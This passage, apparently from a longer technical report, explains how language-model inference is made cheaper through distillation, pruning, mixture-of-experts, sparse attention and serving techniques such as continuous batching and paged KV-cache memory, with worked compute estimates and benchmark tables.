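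A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on the text. This works even when the developer cannot see the teacher's probabilities. However, the student practises only on the teacher's text, and in use it has to continue from its own mistakes. If a student makes an error on one token in 1,000 and every later token is then wrong too, a 100-token answer will contain about 5 wrong tokens on average, compared with 0.1 if the student recovered at once. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length. The problem is especially serious for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens per answer.

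On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each token. The penalty for a token is

ln p(student) − ln p(teacher)

If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is ln 50, or 3.9, and if they agree, it is zero. The teacher processes the whole attempt in parallel, as in prefill, which takes much less computing time than writing an answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The phrases that began this reasoning received the largest penalties, while the wrong final answer received none because it followed predictably from the text before it.

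If the student never tries the right token during on-policy distillation, penalising its other choices does little to teach it what to write instead. Developers therefore usually train the student on teacher-written answers first, then switch to on-policy distillation. Alibaba's Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter student after the first stage and compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers for being correct. The tests included AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

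| Training of Qwen3 8B | AIME'24 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours for the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines reproduced the effect, raising a student from 60% to 70% on AIME'24 with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than training on more teacher-written answers, based on an extrapolation to 2 million prompts. The teacher was the finished Qwen3 8B, the same size as the student, so the result shows how much compute it takes to transfer a skill but not much about how far a developer can shrink a model.

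### When distillation beats ordinary training

Running a teacher takes compute that could have gone into training the student longer. To find out when distillation is worth that compute, Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some runs, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes at several fixed compute budgets. In others, they kept the students fixed and varied the size and training of the teachers. They measured loss on unseen text rather than performance on tasks.

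Their formula for ordinary training gives the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens:

L = E + (A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>)<sup>γ</sup>

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to the data. The loss of a distilled student, L<sub>S</sub>, starts from the teacher's loss, L<sub>T</sub>:

L<sub>S</sub> = L<sub>T</sub> + g × (A ÷ N<sub>S</sub><sup>α′</sup> + B ÷ D<sub>S</sub><sup>β′</sup>)<sup>γ′</sup>

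g = L<sub>T</sub><sup>−c₀</sup> × (1 + (L<sub>T</sub> ÷ (d₁ × L₀))<sup>1 ÷ f₁</sup>)<sup>−c₁ × f₁</sup>

L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%. It omits the teacher's size because two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students.

The formula also explains why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Improving the teacher lowers L<sub>T</sub> but raises g, which represents how hard the teacher is to imitate. The student improves until g starts to rise faster than L<sub>T</sub> falls, and then it gets worse. A student with more parameters or more training data reaches this point only with a stronger teacher. Lu and Liu saw the same reversal in benchmark accuracy when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers. Among the teachers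 trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised the student's accuracy by 4.3% relative to ordinary training, one of 3.8 billion parameters by 3.5% and one of 8 billion by 2.8%.

A simplified version of the cost formula in Busbridge and colleagues is

compute = 6 × N<sub>S</sub> × D<sub>S</sub> + 2 × N<sub>T</sub> × D<sub>S</sub> + 6 × N<sub>T</sub> × D<sub>T</sub>

Distillation requires compute to train the teacher, run the teacher on the student's training text, and train the student. For a 30-billion-parameter teacher trained on 600 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter student trained on 1 trillion, training the teacher takes 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and the other two steps take 0.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> each. With the same total compute, the developer could instead train the student without distillation on 3.8 times as many tokens.

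If the teacher needs no extra compute, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does as well. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is always better. Distillation therefore suits companies that already have a large model or that want several small ones.

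Even an existing teacher can take a lot of compute to run. In Lu and Liu's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy from 40.1% to about 41.8%, a relative gain of 4.3%. Ordinary training reached that level with 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion. The extra 30 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, while running the teacher took 8 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Benchmark averages are noisy, so this comparison is rough, but here distillation would save compute only if at least three students reused the teacher's stored probabilities.

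### Training a small model for longer

A developer can also get a good small model without a teacher, by training it on far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that minimise training compute. This takes more compute during training but less for every token served. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and serving takes about two, so it is easy to calculate how many tokens the model must serve before it saves compute overall.

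Suppose a developer can get the same quality by training a 20-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens or a 10-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion. These token counts are illustrative.

- The larger model costs 6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion = 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train.
- The smaller model costs 6 × 10 billion × 4 trillion = 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> more.
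- Each token served by the smaller model saves 2 × 10 billion = 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations.
- The extra training pays for itself after 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> ÷ 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> = 6 trillion served tokens.

Serving 6 trillion tokens would take 600 days at 10 billion tokens a day, or six days at 1 trillion a day. After serving 60 trillion tokens, the smaller model would have used 43% less total compute, including training.

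The break-even point comes sooner when measured in chip time, because chips do less useful work per second when serving than when training. If training ran at 40% of the chips' peak and serving either model ran at 5%, as in the earlier example with 24 requests, the smaller model would break even after 0.75 trillion tokens.

The approach has a limit. In the formula for ordinary training, unlimited text removes the term with D but leaves a loss of E + (A ÷ N<sup>α</sup>)<sup>γ</sup>. If the larger model's loss is already lower than that, no amount of training will let the smaller one match it. Shrinking the model also brings diminishing returns before that limit. If halving the model again, to 5 billion parameters, required 30 trillion training tokens, the second halving would save compute overall only after another 66 trillion served tokens. Busbridge and colleagues suggest distillation as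 a possible way to get models like these with less training compute.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the small models of 2026

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with smaller student models distilled from it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the method as ordinary training of existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text that R1 wrote. Trained on 800,000 examples, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME'24 and the 14-billion-parameter student scored 69.7%, according to Thinking Machines. Like DeepSeek V3, R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so the 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of the arithmetic per token. A later 8-billion-parameter student reached 86%, but better distillation alone does not explain the gain, because that student learned from an updated R1 and started from a newer Qwen model.

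By July 2026 a student model could match or beat its teacher on many tests. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives scores for Inkling-Small, which uses 12 billion of its 276 billion parameters for each token, and for its teacher, Inkling, which uses 41 billion of 975 billion.

| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (many tests combined) | 40 | 41 |
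| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| Tau 3 Banking (customer service) | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified (recalling facts) | 20.6% | 43.9% |

The student needs 3.4 times less arithmetic per token than Inkling. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, it scored slightly higher and wrote shorter answers, averaging 23,000 tokens per task against Inkling's 28,600. It therefore needed about 4.2 times less arithmetic per task.

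Distillation accounts for only part of Inkling-Small's performance. According to *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), Thinking Machines trained the model later than its teacher, Inkling, with a better data mix and an improved recipe. The company used on-policy distillation from Inkling for an earlier version, then continued with two weeks of reinforcement learning on coding. No published experiment separates the effects of these changes.

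Other small models show similar gains. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained partly with on-policy distillation in several subject areas, uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. It reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and International Olympiad in Informatics, and outperformed Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model with four times as many active parameters, on key mathematics and coding tests. *Recipe for Smaller, Capable Models* reports that Ministral 3 14B, a distilled model from the French company Mistral, beat its larger parent by 1 to 12 percentage points on tests of mathematics and image understanding and tied with it on Python coding.

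Distillation does not always make models smaller. Hugging Face found that in many 2026 projects the teachers are the same size as the student. Developers train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other areas, then distil them into one model, as with DeepSeek-V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This improves the model's quality at a given running cost, so it counts as an efficiency gain at fixed capability.

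Small models also improve through changes in design. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a November 2026 model with 26.4 billion parameters that runs its middle layers three times for each token. Counting the repeats, it uses 5.4 billion parameters per token. In Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), it scored 20 on a combined index, the same as Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model that uses five times as many parameters per token. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more tokens, which offset some of the reduction in compute. Artificial Analysis puts the reduction at about 2.8×, although its parameter and token figures give 3.6×. Small models can still score well below larger ones in the same family. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports a score of 31 for Inkling 2 Small, which has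 17 billion active parameters.

### The teacher's cost and the untested tasks

These savings may be overstated, because the student's low running cost excludes the cost of the teacher and the student was tested on a narrow set of tasks.

The compute used by the teacher matters less as the student serves more tokens. An operator that already has the 30-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example could serve it or distil a 10-billion-parameter student. Training the student and running the teacher on the student's training text would take 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If the student were good enough to replace the teacher, it would save 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per token served, so distillation would reduce total compute once the student had served more than 3 trillion tokens.

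Distillation takes far less compute when a suitable small model already exists. In Thinking Machines' experiment, teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to reason took about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, including those used to generate the teacher's answers and assuming the teacher had 32 billion parameters. Serving the small model instead of a 32-billion-parameter one would save that many operations after about 29 billion tokens. The objection that distillation itself takes compute therefore matters mainly for models with few users.

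The concern about narrow tests has more support. Inkling-Small roughly equals its teacher on the combined index but recalls less than half as many facts on SimpleQA Verified. Thinking Machines says that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its total parameter count, and found that running layers repeatedly did not improve knowledge. But size cannot explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is almost the same size as Inkling-Small, scored 34.1% on the same test.

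Averages can hide losses in smaller experiments too. *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (2026) compresses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a student that keeps 92% of its average score on seven tests. The share ranges from 98% on one test to 84% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Even these figures overstate how much the student kept, because a model that guesses at random gets about 25% on a four-option test. On ARC-Challenge, the student kept only about 70% of the teacher's margin over random guessing.

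Students may also gain reliability more than new ability. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested small students on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after on-policy distillation. Every student's average score on a single attempt rose, but on any given set it did not exceed the share of problems that the same student had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. The improvement still saves computation, since one attempt can replace several. However, one 4-billion-parameter student stayed clearly ahead of its earlier version on the hardest problems even when both had many attempts.

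Lu and Liu provide the best evidence against the view that distillation merely teaches students to copy a narrow style. They tested students on 11 collections of text that differed from the training data, including code, legal documents and medical papers. The best teacher improved the student's predictions on these collections by 8.9%, compared with at most 4.3% on text like the training data. If students were only copying a narrow style, the gain should have been smaller on unfamiliar text.

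This is consistent with the losses in factual recall because the baselines differ. Lu and Liu compared distilled students with ordinarily trained models of the same size, while the Inkling scores compare a student with a much larger teacher. Distillation can improve a small model across many kinds of text and still leave it with less knowledge than its teacher.

How much an operator saves therefore depends on the kinds of requests it serves. Inkling-Small can replace Inkling for much coding and reasoning work. For factual questions it would need web search, which made the two models' BrowseComp scores level but adds tokens to every request. The banking scores show that tools do not close every gap between the models.

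## Experiments on sparsity

Sparsity means skipping part of a model's calculation. Three methods do this, with very different results. Pruning deletes weights from a trained model. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps all its weights but uses only some of them for each token. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

Pruning and mixture-of-experts (MoE) save the most in the feed-forward networks, which hold most of a model's weights. These networks follow attention in each layer and process each token separately.

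### Pruning a finished model

The simplest way to prune is to set the smallest weights to zero, but a small weight can matter if its input is large. Suppose the weights 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 multiply inputs with typical sizes of 1, 1, 1 and 10. Removing the two smallest weights would delete 0.1, which contributes most to the result. Wanda, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2024, instead ranks weights by

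score = |w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input over a sample of text. The scores here are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 1.0, so Wanda removes −0.4 and 0.3.

SparseGPT, an earlier method, also adjusts the weights that remain, column by column as GPTQ does. It removes the weights with the smallest

error = w² ÷ [H<sup>−1</sup>]

H is a matrix that records how the inputs vary together, and the formula uses the entry of its inverse that corresponds to the weight. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports removing 50–60% of the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, then the largest open models, with little loss of accuracy. The pruning took under 4.5 hours per model and required no retraining.

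In this result the zeros could fall anywhere, a pattern called unstructured sparsity. This rarely saves time, because chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and a zero takes as long as any other number. Nvidia, AMD and Meta therefore make chips that support a regular pattern called 2:4, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip stores the other two weights and a few bits that record their positions, and it can skip half the multiplications.

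The 2:4 pattern does more damage because it forces the software to delete two weights from every group of four, even where three or four matter. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) applied it to the feed-forward networks of two reasoning models. Qwen3-32B's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT and to 19.0 with Wanda. Seed-OSS-36B's average fell from 73.9 to 65.2 with SparseGPT and to 9.9 with Wanda. These results do not necessarily mean that newer models are more fragile than those of 2023, because both the pattern and the tests were more demanding in these experiments.

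### Why half the weights seldom means half the time

Removing two of every four weights reduces the bytes read for weights by less than half, because the positions of the remaining weights must also be stored. With 16-bit weights and four bits for the positions, a group of four shrinks from 64 bits to 36, a 1.8× reduction. With 8-bit weights the reduction is 1.6×. Pruning also does not shrink the KV cache. In the example of a 30-billion-parameter model serving 24 requests, pruning every weight matrix would shorten a decoding step from 26.6 to 17.8 milliseconds, a 1.5× gain. If the weights were already in 8 bits, the gain would be 1.3×.

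Measured gains are smaller still. *UniPruning* (2025) reports 1.27× higher throughput for Qwen2.5-7B on an Nvidia H200 with eight short requests. The pruned layers ran only 1.30× to 1.34× faster, so most of the shortfall arose in those layers. *D^2Prune* (2026) reports a speedup of about 1.3× for the pruned layers of a Llama 2 model on the older A100. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports a median gain of 1.06× on the MI300A, which is within the margin of error.

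The sparse multiplication routines have fixed overheads, which matter less when the routines process many tokens at once. Lee and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 2× on Nvidia's B200 for very large batches. For small batches the gain was slight, and the sparse version was sometimes slower. Prefill can therefore benefit more than decoding.

Removing whole rows, attention heads or layers avoids the problem, because what remains is an ordinary smaller model. But it tends to reduce accuracy more. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes one model that lost 5% of its performance when only 20% of its parameters were removed, even with some retraining. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) points out that a tenfold saving would require removing at least 90% of the weights, and most of the methods it tested break down at that level.

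### Running only some of the experts

Each layer of an MoE model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one large one. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token. The model runs the few highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, weighted by score. The models below also have one shared expert per layer that runs for every token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per generated token | Active share | Experts chosen per layer |
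|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 6 of 256 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% | 6 of 384 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 32 billion operations to generate a token, excluding attention, while a dense model of the same size would need 1.1 trillion. Processing a prompt takes even less computation per token, with 8 billion active parameters, because most prompt tokens pass through only the first half of the layers.

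The saving in memory traffic is much smaller when an operator serves many users. Different tokens choose different experts, and the chip must read every expert that any token in the batch needs. If each of b tokens chooses 8 of 256 experts at random, the average share of experts that the chip reads is

share = 1 − (1 − 8 ÷ 256)<sup>b</sup>

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read | Saving in expert reads | Saving in expert arithmetic |
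|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 32× | 32× |
| 8 | 22% | 4.5× | 32× |
| 64 | 87% | 1.15× | 32× |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 1× | 32× |

The savings are relative to a model that runs all 256 experts for every token. Real routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, so a real batch uses somewhat fewer experts than the formula gives.

With 64 tokens, each expert that the chip reads serves only about 2.3 of them. Keeping the arithmetic units busy takes roughly 300 tokens per expert, or a batch of about 9,600. Operators approach that batch size by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling the requests of all their users. Each chip then reads only its own experts, but the chips must send tokens to one another. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that does the arithmetic during these transfers, which made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times faster than strong alternatives without it.

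### Mixture-of-experts and dense models compared

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure how much compute an MoE model saves over a dense model of equal quality. As a final test, they trained an MoE model and a dense model on the same 1 trillion tokens. The MoE model used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, while the dense model used all 6.1 billion of its parameters. The MoE model scored slightly higher on benchmarks with about a seventh of the compute.

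It also uses 2.9 times as much memory, so whether it is cheaper to serve depends on the batch size. The table gives estimated decoding step times on one H100 with 16-bit weights. The estimates ignore the KV cache and assume that each token is routed to about 3% of the experts at random.

| Tokens in the batch | MoE model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 64 | 10 ms | 4.1 ms |
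| 1,000 | 12 ms | 12 ms |
| 7,000 | 12 ms | 85 ms |

The MoE model is about seven times faster than the dense model for a single user and for a very large batch. The dense model is faster for batches of roughly 13 to 1,000 tokens. A company with millions of users can pool requests to stay above that range, but a small operator with one chip and a few dozen users may get no benefit from the MoE design.

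A stricter comparison gives both models the same total size, so the MoE model gets no extra memory. For *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025) trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and over 50 of about 7 billion. At equal training compute, MoE models predicted text better than dense ones if they used a suitable share of their parameters, which was about 15–48% in the smaller models. The best share was about 20% at both sizes. On 12 of 16 listed tests, a 7-billion-parameter MoE model with that share beat a dense model trained with nearly twice the compute.

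This advantage depended on more training text. A model that uses less compute per token can train on more tokens with the same total compute, and the best 2-billion-parameter model trained on 4.6 times as many. When the 7-billion-parameter MoE model instead trained on repeated passes over the dense model's text, it won on only 4 of the 16 tests. Its score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about the same as guessing. It still predicted text better than a dense model with equal compute, but these test scores do not fully support the paper's title.

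The 20% optimum is compatible with current models, which use 3–5% of their parameters, because Li and colleagues fixed the total size, so a smaller active share meant fewer active parameters. A developer with memory to spare can keep the active part the same size and add experts, and Tian and colleagues found that efficiency kept improving as the active share fell. Even when memory is limited, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that an MoE model can reach the same loss as a dense one with the same training compute and less memory.

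### Choosing which tokens to attend to

Ordinary attention covers every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. The simplest sparse version covers only recent tokens. DeepSeek's methods instead select relevant parts of the whole text for each new token.

In the version that Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, describe, each token attends to three things:

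- **Summaries of the whole text.** A small network compresses overlapping blocks of 32 tokens, one starting every 16 tokens, into a single key and value each.
- **Selected blocks.** The attention scores of the summaries show which parts of the text are relevant, and the software reads 16 blocks of 64 tokens in full.
- **Recent text.** The last 512 tokens are always included.

The model learns how much weight to give each of the three results. For a text of 65,536 tokens, the chip reads the equivalent of 4,096 + 1,024 + 512 = 5,632 tokens, which is 11.6 times fewer. By the paper's estimate, attention accounts for 70–80% of decoding time at this length, so the whole model would decode about 2.8 to 3.7 times faster.

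Yuan and colleagues trained two 27-billion-parameter models on the same text, one with full attention and one with sparse attention. The sparse model's average scores were slightly higher, at 45.6% against 44.3% on general tests and 46.9% against 43.7% on long texts. The differences are small and come from one pair of models, but the sparse model showed no sign of lost quality.

Adding sparsity to the full-attention model after training worked less well. Three such methods scored between 30.3% and 39.2% on the long texts. A fourth computed all the attention scores and kept only the highest, which saves no time but shows what near-perfect selection would achieve. It scored 42.3%, still below full attention. Better token selection would therefore not have been enough to match full attention, because a model trained with full attention also uses the many tokens with low scores.

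The version that DeepSeek deployed in 2025 selects individual tokens instead of blocks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the "lightning indexer", that scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I<sub>t,s</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>t,j</sub> × max(0, q<sub>t,j</sub> · k<sub>s</sub>)

The indexer has its own short queries q and keys k, and the weights w set the importance of each of its parallel heads j. Full attention then runs on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

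DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model. The developers first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. They then trained the model and indexer together on another 944 billion tokens with sparse attention. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, on short and long texts, and scored four points higher on an independent long-context test. The extra training could have hidden a small drop in performance from sparsity, since the predecessor did not receive it.

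### Cost and quality at a million tokens

Selecting tokens reduces how much of the KV cache the chip reads, but not how much it stores, because a later token may need any part of the text. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that memory on its test system limited decoding to six simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens each, or two of 195,000 each.

DeepSeek-V4 therefore compresses the cache before selecting from it. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and select 512 or 1,024 entries, depending on the model. Others merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, although it has more active parameters. On LongBench-V2, a test with long documents, the base version of V4-Pro scored 51.5% and the smaller V4-Flash 44.7%, compared with 40.2% for V3.2.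 These scores show that heavy compression is compatible with good results, but they don't show that it improves them, because the newer models also had better training data.

The indexer is now the main bottleneck in processing very long texts. It does little work per token, but it must score every token, and *IndexCache* (2026) notes that the indexer's total computation grows with the square of the text's length. According to *AttentionIndex* (2026), scoring and selection account for more than half the time needed to process a million-token prompt: 53% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Eliminating this work would make prefill 2.1 and 2.4 times faster, respectively.

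*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model in which only four of the 40 layers score the whole text. Another four score a pool of at most 16,384 promising positions selected by an earlier layer, 30 reuse a previous layer's selection, and the remaining two attend only to recent tokens. As a result, the arithmetic for each generated token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, with low-precision operations given less weight in the count.

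The layers also share much of their cache. This sharing and 4-bit storage reduce the main cache to 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. The 30-billion-parameter example needs 0.82 GB for only 8,192 tokens. On LongBench-V2 the base model scored 45.2%, slightly above V4-Flash but well below V4-Pro.

### Why pruning has gained less

MoE and sparse attention have become standard parts of large models, while pruning has stayed mostly in research. One reason is that a model trained with sparsity can adapt to it. Pruning usually starts from a model that learned to use all its weights, and the people who prune it often want to avoid further training. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows that a developer can add sparsity to a finished model, but doing so took nearly a trillion tokens of training. Lee and colleagues also write that maintaining quality under the 2:4 pattern often requires substantial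 training.

The speedup from sparsity also depends on which computations are skipped. An MoE model skips whole experts and runs the others as ordinary dense networks, which chips can process efficiently. Pruning scatters zeros throughout every matrix, which makes the skipped work harder for chips to exploit. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes the limited industrial use of advanced pruning methods to complicated implementation, poor hardware compatibility and too little testing on large tasks.

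Pruning also competes with quantisation, which anyone with the model's weights can apply. In experiments by Kurtić and colleagues, 4-bit weights cut the cost of single queries by a factor of 2.1 to 5.2, with small losses of accuracy. The 2:4 sparsity pattern typically gives a gain of 1.2× to 1.4×, often with larger losses of accuracy.

The best case for reviving sparsity involves removing fewer weights. *SlideSparse* (2026) argues that removing 50% of the weights often harms a language model too much, and it runs milder patterns, such as two zeros in every eight weights, on existing 2:4 hardware. However, Lee and colleagues report that its method speeds up decoding on a B200 by at most 1.04× when a quarter of the weights are zero.

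Lee and colleagues instead split each feed-forward matrix into a 2:4 part and a dense part, which holds the most important weights. Removing a quarter of the feed-forward weights lowered Qwen3-32B's average score from 71.7 to 70.8 and Seed-OSS-36B's from 73.9 to 73.1. A bad choice of the same number of weights cut a mathematics score from 76.7% to 8.9%. Decoding on a B200 with 32 requests became up to 1.2 times faster.

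This gain came on top of 8-bit quantisation, but it would probably shrink with 4-bit weights, because the positions of the remaining weights would take up a larger share of the memory. With four position bits per group, even a fully 2:4 matrix would need only a quarter less memory than a dense one.

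## Experiments on decoding and serving software

Quantisation, distillation and sparsity change the model, but serving engines save computation by changing only how it runs, so its answers stay the same apart from small rounding differences. Early engines left chips idle, reserved memory they never used and moved data unnecessarily. Three methods removed most of this waste, and current engines include all of them. Researchers are now trying to reuse the results of processing earlier text and to produce several tokens per pass.

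### Continuous batching

Early serving engines processed requests in fixed batches. They padded the texts to equal length and started no new request until the longest answer in the batch was complete. If four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and has 4,000 token slots, but only 1,600 of them produce a useful token.

The research system Orca introduced scheduling after every step, which engineers now call continuous batching. When a request finishes, it leaves the batch immediately and a waiting request takes its place.

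Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, compared their new engine, vLLM, with FasterTransformer, which batched whole requests, and with their own reimplementation of Orca, whose code was not public. At similar latency, vLLM handled up to 22 times as many requests per second as FasterTransformer, and up to 8 times as many as a version of Orca that wasted about as much memory as FasterTransformer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of the gain from continuous batching alone, nearly 3×, although the two maxima may come from different models.

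### Paged cache memory

Once systems used continuous batching, KV cache memory limited the batch size. Because answer lengths are unpredictable, earlier systems reserved a contiguous block of memory large enough for the longest possible text. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in these systems held actual tokens.

PagedAttention borrows paging from operating systems. It divides each request's key-value cache into blocks of 16 tokens, which can be anywhere in memory, and records their locations in a table. It adds a block only when the last one is full, so a request wastes space for at most 15 tokens. On a 40 GB A100, the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B leaves room for about 15,700 cached tokens. Reserving space for 2,048 tokens per request allows seven requests at once. If the texts average 500 tokens, paging allows about 31.

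Looking up the blocks made the attention calculation 20–26% slower than FasterTransformer's, but the larger batches more than made up for this. On ChatGPT conversations shared by users, vLLM sustained 2.7 to 8 times the request rate of the version of Orca that always reserved memory for the maximum length, and 1.7 to 2.7 times that of an idealised version that knew the length of every answer in advance. The advantage shrank when a 175-billion-parameter model processed short texts on eight chips with plenty of spare memory, because arithmetic speed then limited both systems.

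### Memory-aware attention

During prefill, attention compares the prompt's tokens with one another. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the full table of scores has 67 million entries in each attention head. Standard software wrote this table to the chip's main memory, read it back to turn the scores into probabilities, then wrote the probabilities to memory and read them again.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that never writes out the full table of attention scores. It processes the scores in small tiles that fit in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. This memory is roughly ten times as fast as main memory, but an A100 has only about 20 MB of it.

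Turning scores into probabilities normally requires the sum of a whole row. FlashAttention keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum, ℓ, and updates both after each tile:

m<sub>new</sub> = max(m, m<sub>tile</sub>)

ℓ<sub>new</sub> = e<sup>m − m<sub>new</sub></sup> × ℓ + e<sup>m<sub>tile</sub> − m<sub>new</sub></sup> × ℓ<sub>tile</sub>

It rescales the partial result in the same way, so the final answer is mathematically identical to standard attention.

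In a test with GPT-2 medium on an A100, FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and runtime from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though it did 13% more arithmetic. It ran attention up to 7.6 times faster than the standard PyTorch implementation. These figures overstate the benefit for serving, since the GPT-2 timing includes a backward pass, which only training needs, and attention is only part of a model's work. Decoding also gains less than prefill, because each request adds only one row of attention scores per step and the chip must still read the whole KV cache.

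An operator today starts from a much better baseline than these papers did. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous batching, KV cache management and CUDA graphs among vLLM's default settings. CUDA graphs let a chip replay a recorded series of operations with less overhead. In the paper's tests, SGLang, another open-source engine, used the third version of FlashAttention. Switching from a 2023 engine to a current one could still bring a large gain, but an operator running a current engine already has it. Smaller software changes continue, and repeated benchmarks on the same hardware measure their combined effect.

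### Prefix caching

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the engine can reuse the first one's cache and start prefill where the second differs. Kwon and colleagues tested this on translation requests that began with the same examples. Compared with the idealised Orca, throughput was 1.67 times higher when the requests shared 80 tokens and 3.58 times higher when they shared 341.

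Coding agents share far more input between calls. An agent calls the model, runs a tool such as a software test, adds the result to its history and sends the whole history back to the model. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The median call had 119,000 tokens of cached history, 875 tokens of other input and 214 tokens of output.

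The cache supplied 95.7% of all input tokens, in line with the hit rates above 95% that Quilici and colleagues report. The providers therefore processed 2.3 billion input tokens instead of 54.9 billion, about 23 times fewer. For the 30-billion-parameter example on an H100, the prefill arithmetic, excluding attention, would take 7.2 seconds for 119,875 tokens and 0.05 seconds for 875.

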